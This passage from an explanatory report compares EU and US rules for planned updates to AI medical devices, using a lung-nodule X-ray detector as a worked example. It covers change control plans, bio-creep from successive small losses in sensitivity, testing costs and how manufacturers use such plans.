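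Change A, the quarterly retraining, is not a substantial modification if the initial assessment covered the procedure, the type of data, the tests and the two floors. The floors alone would be a poor safeguard because they apply to averages across all patients. For example, a test set might contain 50 nodules in patients under 70 and 50 in older patients. If the certified version finds 46 in each group, and a retrained version finds 49 in the younger group and 42 in the older one, overall sensitivity is 91%, still above the 90% floor, but sensitivity in older patients has fallen from 92% to 84%. The plan should therefore also set floors for important groups of patients. Without any plan, the manufacturer would have to work out after each retraining whether the new version affected compliance.

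Change B, the threshold adjustment, falls under the exemption for learning systems if it was part of the original design and the documentation describes its limits. If the manufacturer adds it later without having planned it, it is probably a substantial modification, since it affects accuracy and introduces the risk of feedback loops. Changes A and B can also interfere with each other, much as the linked hospital systems can. A retrained model may score the same X-rays differently, so a threshold that gave 92% sensitivity before the retraining may give less afterwards. The manufacturer therefore has to retest the permitted range with every new version.

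Change C, the version with 89% sensitivity, falls outside the plan, but it is a substantial modification only if it also affects compliance. The manufacturer could argue that 89% is still an appropriate level of accuracy, but that argument would be hard to win because the manufacturer itself set the minimum at 90%. If the notified body had accepted a minimum of 88%, the plan would have covered this version, so manufacturers have an incentive to ask for wide limits at the start.

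Change D, the extension to children, modifies the intended purpose, so it is a substantial modification unless the manufacturer planned it in the initial conformity assessment. Read literally, Article 3(23) would allow the manufacturer to plan such a change. Hogan Lovells expects the exemption in Article 43(4) to cover only gradual changes that do not substantially alter a device's function or intended use. Notified bodies would have good reason to be just as strict about a locked model. They would want evidence from children before accepting the planned change, and a manufacturer that had such evidence could certify the detector for children from the start.

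## How do US change control plans work, and how do they differ from the EU rules?

In the United States, manufacturers can already use the predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) that the proposed MDR revision would bring to the EU. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, reviews the plan and the device in one submission.

### The legal basis

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes three main routes to the US market. In a 510(k) notification, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. De Novo classification is for low-to-moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, and high-risk devices need premarket approval. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route.

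Once FDA has cleared a device through a 510(k), the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". In the second quarter of 2026, FDA took a median of 170.5 days to decide on a traditional 510(k) for an AI device, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). A manufacturer that retrained its detector every quarter would have the next version ready before FDA had decided on the previous one.

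Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, removes the need for a new submission if a change is consistent with a plan that FDA has approved. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

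Section 515C also allows competitors to use only the version of a device from before its planned changes as a predicate. Otherwise, a competitor could get its own product cleared by comparing it with a version that FDA had never examined.

### The three parts of a plan

Section 515C applies to all kinds of device. FDA issued separate final guidance for AI in December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and its website now lists an August 2025 version. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends a plan in three parts.

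The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards. It also states how often the manufacturer will update the device. FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

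- data, including who decides the right answer for each case and how the manufacturer keeps test cases away from the developers
- retraining, including what triggers it and which parts of the model may change
- performance tests, with the statistical methods and the results a new version must achieve
- release, including how users learn of the update and how the manufacturer monitors it afterwards

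The protocol should state that if a test failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer will record it and will not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For the lung-nodule detector, the assessment would have to address the risk that retraining disrupts the alert thresholds at individual hospitals.

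If FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on the plan, FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws it from the submission. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new submission. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can respond with legal action such as seizure or an injunction.

### Which changes a plan can cover

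Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA also considers most changes to the indications for use, which include the intended patients, too hard to assess in advance. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, supporting new scanners, and improving performance in a subgroup of the patients already covered.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the lung-nodule detector. Software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its plan covers higher sensitivity and additional X-ray machines. The manufacturer then uses the same images to train a model that detects a collapsed lung. The new function performs as well as the old one but needs a new submission because the plan did not include it.

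The guidance is more cautious about automatic updates. FDA "will consider" plans that include them, advises manufacturers to set "boundaries or guardrails", and recommends discussing such plans with the agency before submitting them. A plan can also include updates that differ between hospitals if it explains which local conditions justify them. The labelling should then include information on site-specific changes.

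The guidance leaves open how far an AI system may judge which updates are good enough. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another, but does not specify the evidence needed for a change that an AI judge selected, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change.

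### How acceptable updates can add up to harm

Suppose a plan allows each new version to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the previous one. Ten quarterly updates could then lower the detector's sensitivity from 92% to 82% in two and a half years without breaking the rule, and it would miss 18 of every 100 nodules instead of 8. If each version had to stay within one point of the original instead, sensitivity could not fall below 91%.

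Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for AI devices in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, later published in *Biometrics*. In their main simulation, a manufacturer proposed a new version at each of 200 time points. Each was 2.5 points worse than the current version on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, with the worse measure alternating from one version to the next. A single update looked like a reasonable trade, but two in a row lowered both measures.

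To win approval, a version had to show that it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. The simulation compared different choices of reference version. A second simulation used versions that improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better, every ten rounds. Average sensitivity at the end was as follows:

| Approval rule | Steady decline | Improvement and decline |
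|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last version let the device deteriorate over about nine approved updates. Comparing only with the original prevented this but did badly in the second simulation, because a version could lose most of the earlier improvement and still beat the original. The rule in the bottom row, which also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period, did well in both simulations. But in another simulation, where every proposed version was a clear improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under this rule, against 77.1% for comparison with the last version.

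These results assume that patients and scanners stay much the same, which is doubtful for a detector retrained to keep up with new scanners. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time, the device ended at 63.3% sensitivity under the strictest rule and 77.3% without updates. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), studied approval rules for shifting data. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

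FDA's guidance recommends testing each new version against both the original and the last modified version, which avoids the worst result in each column of the table. But if each comparison allowed a loss of one point, a detector that had improved from 92% to 96% could still slide back to 91%, one point at a time. Comparing each new version with the best earlier one would prevent that. The guidance sets no maximum loss, so the manufacturer proposes a margin and FDA decides whether to accept it.

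### A plan for the quarterly retraining

A short plan for Change A could look like this, with invented details where the example has none:

- **Change:** Every three months, the manufacturer retrains the model on new X-rays of adults from the same types of scanner. The architecture and the intended use stay the same, and every hospital gets the same version.
- **Data:** Test X-rays come from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists decide which ones show a nodule, using later CT scans where available. A separate team holds the test set and regularly replaces part of it.
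- **Tests:** Sensitivity must be at least 90% and specificity at least 86%, and the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval must also clear each floor. On the same X-rays, the new version must be no more than two points worse than the original or the best later version. Patients over 70 and each make of scanner have their own floors.
- **Release:** Hospitals receive the new performance figures before the update and can return to the previous version. If a test fails, the manufacturer records the failure and keeps the old version.
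- **Impact:** The main risks are that the new model misses types of nodule the old one found, and that it shifts the scores on which alert thresholds depend. The manufacturer reviews the nodules that only the old version found and retests the thresholds before each release.

The tests would be expensive. Even if true sensitivity stayed at 92%, the manufacturer would need about 1,300 X-rays with nodules for an 80% chance of showing that it was above 90%. If one patient in 100 has a nodule, the manufacturer would have to collect about 130,000 ordinary X-rays or seek out patients with nodules.

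Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% has about a 5% chance of passing the sensitivity test. If the manufacturer tested twenty such versions over five years, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%.

FDA might still object that the floors allow both figures to fall. In its example of patient-monitoring software, the manufacturer may accept slightly lower sensitivity only in return for significantly fewer false alarms. A retraining that made the detector worse on both measures would be hard to describe as meant to "maintain or improve" safety or effectiveness.

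### The other three changes

Change B, the automatic threshold adjustment, is eligible for a plan, but it would be the hardest to get approved because it is automatic and differs at each hospital. The plan would have to specify the same limits, triggers and fallback as for the AI Act. The manufacturer would also need a way to monitor performance at each hospital, since a good average could hide one badly adjusted site.

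Change C, the version with 89% sensitivity, fails the plan's test, so the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer could submit a new 510(k) and argue that a gain in specificity made up for the lost sensitivity. If an investigation showed that, say, a file error had mislabelled some of the test X-rays, the manufacturer could correct the labels and test again.

Change D, the extension to children, needs a new submission. FDA gives the use of data from a patient group outside the intended population as an example of a change beyond the plan. A plan could include retraining to improve results in adults with emphysema, because the detector is already intended for them.

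### How manufacturers use the plans

Most AI devices that FDA authorises do not have a change control plan. In 2024, 28 of the 168 authorised devices had one (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Innolitics counted 30 among 295 clearances in 2025 (10%) and 12 among 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 (14%). The counts may not use the same methods, but they show no rapid growth.

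These plans cover more than routine retraining. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes the public summary for Clarius OB AI, software that measures a fetus on ultrasound images. The software's plan has four modifications, including a change to the model's architecture. Three of the four are meant to improve performance.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring from CT scans, shows how such a plan works. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the original version with an update that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Among 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease, the update had a sensitivity of 44.6%, compared with 41.0% for the original, and a specificity of 88.0%, compared with 86.6%. The differences could be due to chance, but the update passed because the plan only required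 it to be less than ten percentage points worse on each measure and to meet the original performance targets.

That margin is wide enough for a single update to the lung-nodule detector to lose as much sensitivity as the ten one-point losses above. The company tested both versions on the same patients, which makes the comparison more precise, but developers who know how the original did on a test set may make choices that suit that set. In its guidance, FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent this. Some of the study's authors work for the company.

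The public can see only part of most plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a study of authorised plans, the earliest from the third quarter of 2023. The study found a list of modifications for 90% of them, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Even a public summary with all four may omit the exact limits, because FDA lets manufacturers withhold trade secrets.

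AI devices that learn continuously still seem to be absent from the market. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on sale were locked. Fibresolve is also a locked model, and the company tested its new version before release.

### How the US and EU schemes compare

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) points out that the basic procedure is the same on both sides: the manufacturer submits planned changes in advance and can then make them if it follows the approved method. The rules around that procedure differ:

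| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Section 515C is binding law. FDA's guidance on the content of plans is not. | The MDR has no rule on plans. The AI Act's rules on planned changes will bind device makers from August 2028. MDCG 2025-6 is not binding. |
| Who approves the plan | FDA | The manufacturer's notified body |
| Detail | Three parts, with data, retraining, tests and release procedure for each change | A description of the changes, expected performance and validation, with no standard format |
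| Scope | Any type of device, but only changes within its intended use | AI systems only under the AI Act, whose definition does not expressly exclude a planned change of purpose |
| Publication | FDA recommends a public summary and information in the labelling | The plan is in the technical documentation, which is not public. The AI Act requires the instructions for use to describe planned changes. |

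The most important difference is legal force. A US manufacturer that follows its plan can rely on a statute if someone claims it should have made a new submission. In the EU, a manufacturer whose notified body accepts the same plan under the MDR must rely on non-binding guidance and an argument about what the original certificate covered.

FDA's approach should also be more consistent, because one agency reviews all the plans and publishes what it expects. EU manufacturers depend on the view of their own notified body. However, the AI Act will require the instructions for use to give hospitals some information about planned changes, which FDA's guidance only recommends.

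*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) observes that both schemes describe versions of a model that do not exist yet, but neither explicitly addresses how often retraining will produce a bad one. This is a weakness because the manufacturer could have half of all retrained versions fail their tests and still release the rest. A high failure rate would suggest that the process is unreliable, and it would give more bad versions a chance to pass by luck.

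### The international document

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the FDA and the EU, has written a common description of these plans. A consultation on the draft ran from October to December 2025 and drew 143 comments from 10 stakeholders. Some comments were about using plans more broadly and how regulators should authorise changes to a plan. IMDRF published the final version, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, in August 2026.

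The document does not bind notified bodies, and it cannot create an exception to the MDR's rules on changes. In the EU, it will probably serve as a basis for guidance. Recital 5 of the MDR already calls for taking IMDRF guidance into account as far as possible. If the revision of the MDR introduced change control plans, MDCG would also need a description of what they should contain. Until then, a manufacturer can use the document to structure a plan for its notified body, which can still ask for something else.
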